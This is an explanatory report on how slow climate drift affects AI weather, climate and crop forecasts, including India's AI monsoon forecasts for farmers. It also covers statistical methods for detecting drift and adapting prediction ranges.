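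Of the three remedies, stable drivers have the best measured support for use over decades, but they improved the ROC AUC by only 0.02 to 0.05 over the best standard measures, in simulations where farming never changed. Synthetic extremes reduced errors by more, but the evidence covers only three months of one year, two of them cold. Physical knowledge has predicted global climate trends on cropland well, though not regional ones, and these studies did not measure how much it adds to a learned yield model. All three mainly address input shift, so none would have revealed that Malawi's farmers had switched to faster-maturing maize.

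## AI weather forecasts for farmers in a warming climate

Steady drift in the climate should harm AI weather forecasts less than crop forecasts. An AI weather model can learn from the state of the whole atmosphere every few hours, while a crop model has only one harvest a year to learn from. The weather model also starts each forecast from current observations, which already reflect the warming so far. Drift is a larger risk for learned models that simulate the climate decades ahead, and for the historical records that forecasters combine with AI forecasts to produce what farmers receive.

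### Learning from reconstructed weather

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based weather model. As Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, a neural network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a short time later, often six hours. Training adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to ERA5. To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own prediction as the next input, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 predictions.

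Most of these models train on the years from 1979, when the satellite era began, to about 2018. As the climate warms, they have to forecast more weather that is near or beyond the warm extremes of those years. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ERA5's global monthly averages for 1979–1988 with those of later periods and found stronger statistical evidence of a difference with each successive period. Global averages smooth out local weather, though, so drift is much harder to see in a single farming district.

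Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat this drift as an input shift because the laws of physics stay the same. That holds only if a model's inputs include everything that affects the weather it forecasts. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, does not take sea surface temperatures as input. If the same air leads to different weather over a warmer sea, the relationship between GraphCast's inputs and the weather changes as the sea warms.

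A weather forecast restarts from new observations every day, so the model only has to handle the warming that has already happened. A climate emulator is a learned model that imitates all or part of a physics-based climate model with less computation. Scientists may use it to simulate decades under greenhouse gas levels that have never occurred, with no observations to correct it along the way.

### Record-breaking weather

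Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested record temperatures and winds around the world and found that AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, compared with physics-based models. The problem was worst for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the comparison was unfair.

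Their objection is that the AI models in such tests usually give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pushes the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has a 70 percent chance of reaching 36°C and a 30 percent chance of reaching 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 37.8°C, so a model that gives this average will not forecast a record, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A single run of a physics-based model shows one possible outcome, so it will show 42°C in about three such cases out of ten.

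Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using temperatures over land in 2022. They also tested the ECMWF ensemble after a standard statistical correction. They defined a record as any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour.

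| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The Brier scores and the last column are for forecasts three days ahead, while the share of missed records covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. In the last column, 1.48 means records occurred 48 percent more often than the ensemble implied. The statistical correction prevented most complete misses but made the ensemble predict too many records.

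The ranking depends partly on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, its detailed estimate of current conditions. ERA5 and this analysis each contain hundreds of thousands of local records for 2022, but only about half of ERA5's records also appear in the analysis. When they used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost most of their lead, and the ECMWF ensemble gave better probabilities of records at midnight Greenwich time.

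The AI models again did better, by 7 to 19 percent, when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. But about half of the record highs at those stations were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for ECMWF's. The study covers only heat in a single year, so it doesn't show whether AI models underestimate record cold or wind.

Removing extreme events from the training data and retraining the model tests extrapolation more directly, and Wessel and colleagues recommend it as further evidence. Sun and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI model FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of category 3 or above, then tested it on category 5 storms. The retrained model forecast global weather about as well as before but could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept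 some skill at forecasting them there, which suggests that it had learned from storms in other basins.

This may explain why AI models can do well on local heat records and still fail to extrapolate. A temperature that breaks London's record is familiar in southern Spain, so a model trained on global data has examples of similar heat. The retrained FourCastNet had no examples of strong cyclones from anywhere. If this explanation is right, steady warming will cause the most trouble in the hottest farming regions, because the training data will have no examples from anywhere hotter.

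### Climate emulators under shifted conditions

Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, trained four neural networks to imitate five physics-based climate models. The networks predicted monthly temperature and precipitation from emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, soot and sulphur dioxide. In the baseline test, they trained on data for 1850–2014 and three future emissions scenarios, then made predictions for a fourth, medium scenario. The table shows how the temperature error, averaged over the five climate models, changed from this baseline in other tests. ClimaX Frozen is a version of ClimaX with part of the network held fixed.

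| Test data | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX | ClimaX Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023, after training on 1850–2014 only | −18% | −2% | −6% | −18% |
| Low emissions | +54% | −1% | +74% | +79% |
| High emissions | −15% | 0% | +5% | −3% |
| Very high emissions | +48% | 0% | +15% | +14% |

The low and very high scenarios are at the ends of the range, so a network trained on the others must extrapolate to them. Three of the four networks did worse on both. The high scenario lies between others that remained in the training data, and errors on it changed much less.

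The years 2015–2023 came immediately after the training data, so they were probably easier to predict than the baseline test period, which ran until 2100 and included much more warming. The smaller errors for those nine years are therefore not good evidence that the networks can handle drift, because the percentage change could come from an easier test rather than a better model.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues measured the harm from a shift in data by dividing a model's error on unfamiliar data by the error of the same kind of model trained on that data. A ratio of 1 means the shift did no harm. They studied emulators of small-scale processes, such as clouds, that run inside a larger climate model. They trained each emulator on one season in one region and tested it on the other three seasons, for a total of 336 emulators and 1,008 tests.

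They measured the shift between two seasons with the energy distance. If X and X′ are random samples from one season and Y and Y′ are random samples from the other, it is

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where E means the average and ‖ ‖ the distance between two samples. The result is zero if the seasons have identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The error ratio generally rose with this distance, in every region and for every type of model. There were exceptions, including some cases in which a model trained on another season did better than one trained on the test season.

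The shift between seasons is only a stand-in for warming. To test how well it works as one, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained up to 200 simple neural networks to predict monthly precipitation from other weather variables, using data from 1979–1988, and tested them on data from 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the networks that performed better under a change of season also performed better under the change over four decades. This supports using seasons to compare models, but it doesn't show how large an emulator's errors will be in a warmer climate.

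They also tried building physical knowledge into an emulator of sunlight and heat radiation at the ground. A set of physical formulas with only 38 adjustable numbers was least affected by a change of season but also least accurate in the season used for training. A model with separate neural networks for clear and cloudy skies was more accurate than the formulas and less affected by the change than ordinary neural networks.

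### Forecasting the start of India's monsoon

In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's local start to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The start date matters because many farmers depend on rain, and seedlings planted in an early wet spell can die if a dry period follows. William Boos, an atmospheric scientist who worked on the forecasts, says planting at the wrong time can cost farmers a large fraction of their savings (quoted in Marcou, 2026, *The rains are coming*).

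Masiwal and colleagues report that Boos and other researchers in a group based at the University of Chicago tested six AI models and chose two, ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM. AIFS is purely a neural network, while NeuralGCM combines physical equations for large-scale air movements with neural networks for smaller processes. The choice was partly practical, because GenCast also did well but needed about 100 times as much computing, so the researchers couldn't test it on as many years.

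The researchers tested the models on years outside their training data, using 2019–2024 and, for most models, 1965–1978. In the recent period, most models' forecasts for the next 15 days were about two days closer to the monsoon's actual start date in central India's core monsoon zone than the historical average was. For 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than the average. The forecast probabilities were generally overconfident. *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence in high-probability forecasts of false starts.

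These years are a limited test of drift. AIFS was trained on data up to 2022, so only 2023 and 2024 were both recent and outside its training data. Neither chosen model was trained on data from 1965–1978, but the climate was cooler then.

### Combining AI forecasts with historical dates

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, explain how the team corrected the overconfidence. They began with the historical distribution of start dates, which they updated to reflect what any farmer can see: whether the rains have started. The updated probability is

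P(start next week, given no start yet) = P(start next week) / P(no start yet).

In one area, the historical probability that the rains start in the week after 26 June is 9 percent. If they haven't started by 26 June, that probability rises to 42 percent. This implies that the historical probability of the rains starting after 26 June is about 21 percent, since 0.09/0.21 is roughly 0.42.

A logistic regression then combines these probabilities with the rainfall that AIFS and NeuralGCM forecast for each of the next four weeks. Like the French wheat models, it includes interaction terms, so a forecast wet spell can count for more at a time of year when the rains usually last. This helps because a start is true only if no ten-day dry spell occurs in the following 30 days, and the AI models can't forecast rainfall reliably that far ahead.

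Aitken and colleagues tested the combination on each year from 2000 to 2024 after fitting it to the other years. As in the German crop test, the training data were not limited to years before the test year. One week ahead, the combination's Brier score was about 15 percent better than that of the updated historical probabilities. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted for four weeks, or three weeks in the 1965–1978 test.

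The ministry gave farmers probabilities for each week instead of a single date. A farmer with no other income may decide not to plant if there is a 30 percent chance of a false start, while one with a relative in paid work may take the risk. Aitken and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are accurate, each farmer does at least as well on average with the probabilities as with a yes-or-no message based on them. Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that designed the messages, tested several rounds of wording with farmers. The ministry then sent weekly updates by text message.

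### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

The monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May 2025, eight days early, but on 29 May it stopped moving north for more than two weeks. Starting from conditions on 20 May, both AI models predicted the early rain in the south and the dry period that followed across much of central India. The combined forecasts had Brier scores about 20 percent better than those of a fixed climatology.

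This was a success, but the percentage overstates how good the forecasts were. According to Aitken and colleagues, they were about as accurate as in a typical year, while the climatology was unusually inaccurate. Neighbouring areas also shared the pause, so the season provides little more than one independent test. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes accurate predictions up to four weeks ahead, but over many years the method's advantage was greatest one week ahead.

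In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched an AI system that forecasts the monsoon up to four weeks ahead for 3,196 blocks (local administrative areas), according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that on 15 May the department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, on 26 May, five days earlier than usual. It arrived about five days after the forecast's four-day margin of error ended, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026).

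The date the rains start in Kerala has little correlation with when they start elsewhere in India, so that miss isn't evidence against the local AI forecasts. The season's total rainfall doesn't test them either. According to *Monsoon-2026* (Sharma, 2026), it was 13 percent below normal in a strong El Niño year, partly because of a long break in the rains in August. A fair test would compare the probabilities forecast for each block with the date its rains began.

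### Which safeguards address drift

Starting from current observations is the main protection against drift, but the Indian system did so only partly. NeuralGCM needs sea surface temperatures, and Masiwal and colleagues gave it averages for 1979–2017 because the data it required weren't available in real time. The midpoint of that period is 1998, so the temperatures were too cool on average. The averages also leave out El Niño, so a model run this way in 2026 would have had no direct information about the unusually warm Pacific. Adding the average warming since 1998 would reduce the cool bias without requiring live data.

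The historical start dates depend more heavily on the climate being stationary. They come from 124 years of rain-gauge records, all weighted equally. If the rains were starting one day later every decade, the 124-year average would be about six days too early by the earlier formula for lag, compared with a day and a half for a thirty-year average. The regression could correct much of the error present in 2000–2024, but not the error added by later drift. Using a shorter record would be a precaution with little downside, because Aitken and colleagues found that fewer years made the historical probabilities less accurate but hardly affected the combined forecast.

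Updating the probabilities each week also helps if the rains are drifting later, because every dry week moves the forecast later, but it helps less if they are drifting earlier. In 2025 the rains had met the definition in 7 of the 28 forecast areas before the first message went out. This shows what farmers would lose if the messages were timed by an old calendar, though one early season is not evidence of drift.

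Ensembles, probabilities and corrections for overconfidence mainly address ordinary forecast error. The corrections assume that AI models will continue to be overconfident in the same way, which may not be true in hotter weather. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, found that the probabilities learned models gave for California wildfires became much less accurate as temperatures rose. Wildfires are a different problem, but it would be easy to check monsoon forecasts the same way, by scoring them separately for hot and cool conditions.

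The researchers could test the Indian correction more directly by fitting the regression to 2000–2012 and testing it on 2013–2024, using AI forecasts they have already generated. This would show whether a correction learned from older seasons still works in later ones. It would not test the AI models themselves, because they were trained on many of those years.

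## Detecting slow drift from a system's own errors

Tests on old seasons show how well a system would have handled past drift. Once people rely on the system, each new outcome also tests it by showing how far off the latest forecast was. Under steady drift, the errors of a system that doesn't adapt shift further in one direction each year. Drift detectors are algorithms designed to detect this shift early without mistaking ordinary noise for it. With one outcome a year, they usually detect it too late to be of much use.

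### How long a trend takes to show

In the earlier example, the mean rises by 0.05 standard deviations a year. If a forecaster never updates the forecast, the errors contain the whole trend plus the year-to-year noise. A simple test is to fit a straight line to the errors and check whether its slope clearly differs from zero.

The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the errors. Each year's weight is its distance from the middle of the record, divided by the sum of all the squared distances. If the noise is independent and has standard deviation s, the variance of the slope is s² divided by that same sum. For n consecutive years the sum is n(n²−1)/12, so the slope's standard error is

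s√(12/(n(n²−1))).

A common rule is to accept a trend once the slope is at least twice its standard error. For a slope of 0.05s, this requires n(n²−1) to be at least 48/0.05², or 19,200, which first happens at 27 years. By then the mean has moved by 1.3 standard deviations. In the earlier bell-curve example, a shift of one standard deviation made crop failures seven times as common.

Even after 27 years, the test misses the trend about half the time, because the estimated slope is as likely to fall below the true slope as above it. Detecting the trend with 80 percent probability takes 34 years.

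Adding data from more places helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose the forecaster averages the errors from 100 districts with the same trend, and shared weather gives the errors of any two districts a correlation of 0.5. Averaging then removes only about half of the variance, and the time needed to detect the drift falls from 27 years to 22. If the districts' errors were independent, six years would be enough.

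### Adding up small errors

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, which adds up errors of one sign so that many small ones can trigger an alarm together. Let z be the latest error divided by its normal standard deviation, with a positive sign if the outcome was above the forecast. The running total C starts at zero, and after each outcome

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k).

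The detector adds each error, minus an allowance k, to a running total C, and sets C to zero whenever it would become negative. It raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h, and it keeps a separate total for negative errors. The allowance stops ordinary noise from accumulating, and the floor at zero stops a long run of good forecasts from hiding a later problem. With k = 0.5, errors of 0.3, 1.1, −0.2, 0.9 and 1.4 give totals of 0, 0.6, 0, 0.4 and 1.3.

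The usual advice, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, is to set k to half the shift the user wants to catch. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, and a limit of h = 5 then gives one false alarm per 465 observations on average. The table compares this setting with two others when the mean drifts by 0.05 standard deviations a year. The false-alarm intervals for those two come from a standard approximation. The alarm dates leave out noise, which tends to bring the alarm forward by a few years because it can push the total up but not below zero.

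| k | h | Average time between false alarms | Alarm under steady drift | Shift in the mean by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 465 years | year 24 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | about 480 years | year 23 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 3 | about 60 years | year 21 | 1.05 |

Tuning the detector to a smaller shift brings the alarm only one year earlier if false alarms are kept about as rare. Lowering the limit to 3 brings it three years earlier but makes false alarms about eight times as common. No setting in the table gives an alarm before the mean has moved by a full standard deviation.

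The cumulative sum has the advantage of comparing errors with zero rather than with earlier errors. In the earlier example, a thirty-year average that the forecaster updates every year is always 0.78 degrees too cold. Its errors are biased but don't grow, so a detector that looks for a change in the errors will find none. The cumulative sum would raise an alarm after about 19 years, again assuming no noise.

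### Comparing old and new errors

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which both detects drift and decides how much data to keep. Instead of using a fixed window, it lets the window grow while the data look stable and cuts it when they don't. It

1. adds the newest error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to the window;
2. tries every way of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ errors and a newer part of n₁;
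3. drops the older part if the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, and repeats the check on what remains.

With n for the length of the whole window, the limit in its basic form is

ε = √(½(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)).

The user chooses δ, which caps the probability of a false alarm at each step. A common software default is 0.002. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN is also guaranteed to drop the older part with probability at least 1 − δ, which limits missed changes.

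These guarantees hold for any distribution of errors, so the limit ε is high when data are scarce. If ADWIN monitors whether each harvest falls inside an 80 percent prediction range, ε is 0.86 after 30 harvests split in the middle. Even if the range had missed a fifth of the first 15 harvests and all of the last 15, the difference of 0.80 would not trigger an alarm. With the steady drift in the example, a fixed range would miss only about 20 percentage points more often in the newer half than in the older half.

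ADWIN works better when data arrive quickly, but slow drift still delays it. If the miss rate rises by one percentage point every 100 observations, ADWIN makes its first cut after about 2,300 observations, when the miss rate has risen by 23 points. By the earlier formula, the best window for estimating this moving rate is at most about 370 observations, so before the cut ADWIN averages over far too much old data.

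### Changes in confidence

Detectors that watch only how often a classifier is wrong can miss a change in how sure it is. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, proposed a more detailed signal, the prediction uncertainty index:

u = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the true outcome).

Suppose a model gives a 95 percent probability of a normal harvest, and the harvest is normal. The index is 0.05. If the model later gives only 60 percent before another normal harvest, the outcome it rated most likely is still correct, so the error rate stays the same, but the index rises to 0.40.

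The detector collects outcomes in chunks, usually of 1,000 in the experiments. It tries every cut between chunks since the last alarm. For each cut, it sorts the correct predictions into groups by their uncertainty and puts all the wrong predictions into one more group. It then compares the counts before and after the cut with a chi-square test, which adds up

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

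over all the groups. The expected counts are those that would occur if nothing had changed. The test turns the total into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, and the detector raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below a threshold.

Lu and colleagues prove that if the groups keep the same proportions, the error rate also stays the same, but the proportions can change without changing the error rate. The extended version of the paper (2024) gives an example of two windows in which the model is wrong half the time. Its uncertainty is below 0.1 or above 0.9 in one window, but between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 0.9 in the other. The index therefore contains information that the error rate leaves out, but this doesn't prove that a detector using it will be faster or raise fewer false alarms.

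False alarms are a concern because the threshold applies to each cut separately. After 45 chunks there are 44 cuts to test. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99 percent with a threshold of 0.1 and 4 percent with a threshold of 0.001. The real figures are lower because the tests share most of their data, but the detector also repeats the tests with every new chunk.

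In experiments where the classifiers kept learning, the new detector led to the highest accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons with seven older detectors. That count uses the best of three thresholds for the new detector but only one setting for each older one. The strictest threshold, 0.00001, did best most often. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the index is sensitive, but fewer false alarms would explain it equally well. The experiments measured accuracy after the classifiers had adapted, not detection delays or false alarms, so they are only indirect evidence of earlier detection.

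### False alarms and late alarms

The detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that a lower alarm threshold shortens this delay but increases false alarms. It defines drift as any difference between the distributions at two successive times. Under this definition, a steadily warming climate drifts every year, so the delay has no single starting point and the user has to decide how large a shift is worth detecting.

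Gradual change is generally the hardest to detect, even in data streams with thousands of records. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors on 16 streams, and most of the streams with the worst overall scores changed gradually. The paper also reports a smaller comparison on one artificial stream with gradual changes, using the errors of three learning models: naive Bayes (a simple probability model), a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and an adaptive tree that also replaces outdated branches. The table gives the results for ADWIN and the cumulative sum, with times measured in records.

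| Model and detector | Average time between false alarms | Average delay | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes, cumulative sum | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Growing tree, ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Growing tree, cumulative sum | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Adaptive tree, ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Adaptive tree, cumulative sum | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |

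ADWIN was faster than the other detector with all three models and never missed more changes, but it raised false alarms about seven to ten times as often. Different settings could have changed this tradeoff.

Average delays can mislead because they usually cover only the changes that a detector found. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines its delay measure this way and warns that the measure doesn't penalise missed changes. DDM, a detector that reacts when the error rate rises well above its lowest level, had the shortest delay in the comparison by Iovine and colleagues, 358 records with the adaptive tree, but it missed 80 percent of the changes. Its false alarms also depended heavily on the model, coming every 238,456 records with naive Bayes and every 1,408 with the growing tree.

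The trade-off between false alarms and missed changes is severe even when the change is sudden. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested detectors on streams of 20,000 records with a change in the middle. At its default setting, Page-Hinkley, a method closely related to the cumulative sum, had a false-alarm rate of 13 percent and missed 5 percent of changes. When Oda made it strict enough to avoid false alarms on stationary data, it missed every change in one of the two kinds of stream in which a relationship changed.

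### Prediction ranges that adjust after each miss

A system can also respond to its errors continuously, without deciding whether drift has occurred. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build a range around each new forecast. For an 80 percent range, it finds the size that 80 percent of past errors didn't exceed and extends the range that far on each side of the forecast. The range will contain the actual outcome about 80 percent of the time if past and future data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but steady drift breaks this assumption.

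Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the range after every outcome. Let a be the miss rate that the user wants and a(t) the miss rate that the method aims for at time t. The update is

a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a − err),

where err is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and g is the step size. For an 80 percent range, a is 0.20. If g is 0.05, a miss lowers the working target by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. After one miss the method therefore builds an 84 percent range, and it takes four hits to return to 80 percent. Had California used this rule when its April 2021 runoff fell below the 80 percent range, the miss alone would have widened the next range only this much.

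If the working target falls below zero, the range includes every possible outcome, so the next outcome can't be a miss. If it rises above one, the range is empty and the next outcome must be a miss. The working target therefore always stays between −g and 1 + g. Since each outcome moves it by a known amount, the total number of misses can't stray far from the intended number. After T outcomes, the average miss rate differs from a by at most

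(max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (gT).

This guarantee needs no assumption about how the world changes. With a first target of 0.20 and g = 0.05, the bound is 17/T. With one harvest a year, the bound is still about 0.57 after 30 years, so the guarantee allows any miss rate from 0 to 77 percent. It would take 340 harvests to guarantee a miss rate within five percentage points of the target.

A larger step reduces the bound but can make the ranges too wide to be useful. With g = 0.5, the bound after 30 harvests is 0.09. But one miss would lower the target from 0.20 to −0.20, and the next two ranges would include every possible yield.

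The method did much better than its worst-case bound in experiments with frequent outcomes. Gibbs and Candès used it for 90 percent ranges of daily stock volatility, with a step of 0.005. Its coverage over two-year periods stayed about as close to 90 percent as expected from chance variation. Ordinary ranges strayed much further, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae they failed during the 2008 financial crisis. In a test on votes from about 3,000 US counties, sorted by time zone to imitate election night, ordinary ranges lost coverage whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive ones stayed near 90 percent. For 3,000 outcomes, the bound guarantees only that coverage will be within 6 percentage points of 90 percent.

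A range can also have good coverage when the forecast hasn't adapted. Suppose the mean has moved by 1.3 standard deviations and the forecast hasn't changed. An 80 percent range around the old forecast must extend 2.14 standard deviations each way instead of 1.28, so it is two-thirds wider than a range around a corrected forecast. If the method still compares errors with those from before the drift, its working target has to fall from 0.20 to about 0.03. The target falls only after a miss, so with g = 0.05 this drop requires three or four more misses than intended over the 26 years of drift.

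### What the long-run guarantee costs

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, showed that strictly guaranteeing the average miss rate makes ranges worse when nothing is drifting. Even a perfect 80 percent range has lucky and unlucky runs on stable data. In 100 outcomes it misses 20 on average, with a standard deviation of four, and this spread grows with the square root of the number of outcomes. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step keeps the total number of misses within a fixed distance of the intended number, so it has to offset harmless runs of luck by making later ranges too wide or too narrow.

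Gui and colleagues considered rules that keep the miss rate within κT^(−β) of its target, where a larger β makes the guarantee stricter. They compared the resulting ranges with those of an ideal forecaster who knows the true distribution, and counted how often an outcome fell inside only one of the two. On stable data, the smallest total any method can guarantee grows like √T if β is at most one half, the same rate as with no long-run guarantee. It grows like T^β if β is above one half. The total for adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps grows like T^((1+β)/2), which is faster for every β between 0 and 1.

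They also found a method that achieves the best possible rate. It uses an ordinary conformal range unless the next outcome could break the guarantee. In that case, it gives a range that includes everything if a miss would break the guarantee, or an empty range if a hit would. In simulations with 250,000 outcomes, its ranges stayed closer to the ideal than those of adaptive conformal inference.

With κ and β both set to 0.5, this method keeps the number of misses in 30 harvests within 2.7 of the intended six. That is a margin of 9 percentage points, compared with 57 above, but a farmer would gain little from it. The first year's range would include every possible yield, because a single miss would break the guarantee. Under steady drift, an ordinary range would miss more and more often, and the method would have to compensate with more ranges that include every possible yield. Gui and colleagues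 leave open how to keep ranges informative under drift while preserving the guarantee.

Two other methods deal with drift more directly. DriftOCP, from *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026), uses drift detection to choose which past errors to build the range from. Its regret, which measures how far coverage strays from the target over time, is close to the theoretical minimum for both sudden jumps and smooth drift. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recalculate all the past errors in the window with the latest model whenever new data arrive, because the range would otherwise partly reflect the mistakes of models no longer in use. In their experiments, this kept coverage near the target with ranges up to about 30 percent narrower than those of existing methods.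 The efficient version of their method works only for certain kinds of regression, and both methods still have few outcomes to work with when there is one harvest a year.

### Late and missing outcomes

All of these methods require the true outcome soon after each forecast. Gibbs and Candès designed theirs for cases where the outcome arrives before the next forecast, and named outcomes that arrive late or in large batches as open problems. Oda measured the effect of late outcomes on a new detector that identifies the kind of change. The detector normally found a relationship change after 1,300 records. When outcomes arrived 1,000 or 2,000 records late, detection was delayed by exactly that amount, to 2,300 or 3,300 records.

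A detector can find an input shift without outcomes by comparing recent weather with past weather, but it can't find a relationship change that way. In Oda's tests, a detector that used only inputs missed every relationship change. A detector based on errors can't find one until the first affected outcome arrives, so any earlier warning has to come from a direct check of the model's assumptions, like the survey that exposed Malawi's maize error.

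### After an alarm

Errors can rise because the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed or because the inputs have shifted. The right response depends on which happened, but an alarm based on errors doesn't show this.

Oda's detector separates these cases by training two classifiers to tell old records from recent ones. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the outcomes. If the inputs alone distinguish old records from recent ones, the inputs have shifted. If adding the outcomes makes the records easier to tell apart, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. The inputs must exclude the calendar year, which would separate the two periods perfectly even if nothing else had changed.

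Oda recommends retraining the model when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, and keeping it when only the inputs shift. If the old and new inputs hardly overlap, the data can't show whether the relationship has changed, so the system should collect more data. In the experiments, retraining raised accuracy from 60 to 86 percent after one kind of relationship change and from 87 to 92 percent after another. After an input shift, retraining used 2,000 labelled records and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

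The detector had no false alarms in 40 runs and always identified the kind of change correctly, but it was tested on sudden changes in streams of thousands of records. The advice to keep the model after an input shift applies only if the model is accurate for the new inputs, as it was in the experiment. A yield model trained on very few days above 35°C needs new data from hot seasons or hotter regions.

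Under steady drift, one correction is not enough, because the model immediately starts to go out of date again. A second alarm in the same direction is a reason to consider correcting for the trend instead of making another one-time adjustment. Resetting the detector after each correction is also sensible, because it keeps old errors from triggering the next alarm.

How much evidence of drift to wait for depends on how much error a wrong choice would add. Suppose a forecaster is considering switching from a thirty-year average to a nine-year one. Switching raises the squared error by 0.08 if there is no drift, and lowers it by 0.46 if the mean is drifting by 0.05 standard deviations a year. If these are the only two possibilities, switching is better on average once the probability of drift exceeds 14 percent. A forecaster with good reason to expect warming can put the probability above that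 level before collecting any errors, and so doesn't need to wait 27 years for the slope to reach twice its standard error. The forecaster can undo this switch by keeping the older records, but a change that is hard to reverse calls for stronger evidence than this calculation requires.

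## Learning algorithms that discard old data

A farmer choosing between seed varieties sees only the yield of the variety they planted, whereas a forecaster sees the outcome of every season regardless of the forecast. If the climate is drifting, the farmer's old results become less informative, and the only way to get new ones is to plant varieties that may do badly. Several families of learning algorithms handle this by discarding old data and regularly retrying each option.

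### The bandit problem

In the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a decision-maker chooses one of K options in each round and observes only the reward of that option. A farmer, for example, has to plant the variety with the best record often enough to get good harvests, but also try others in case one is better. *Hedging the Drift* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) adds the need to adapt to change, because the record may be out of date.

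Researchers measure the cost of wrong choices as regret. If m(a, t) is the average reward of option a in round t, the dynamic regret over T rounds is the sum over all rounds of

(the highest m(a, t) of any option) − (m(a, t) of the chosen option).

Some older work compares the algorithm only with the best single option for the whole period, which hides what is lost by not switching as conditions drift. Suppose that variety A yields 0.70 in the first season, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.01 less each season after that, while B always yields 0.50. Over 40 seasons A yields 20.2 in total and B yields 20, so a farmer who always plants A has no regret by the older measure. But switching to B after 20 seasons would have yielded 22.1, the highest possible total, so the farmer's dynamic regret is 1.9.

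The variation budget V limits the total change in rewards, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any option's average reward. The example uses 0.39 over 40 seasons. If the largest change is v in every round, V is about vT over T rounds.

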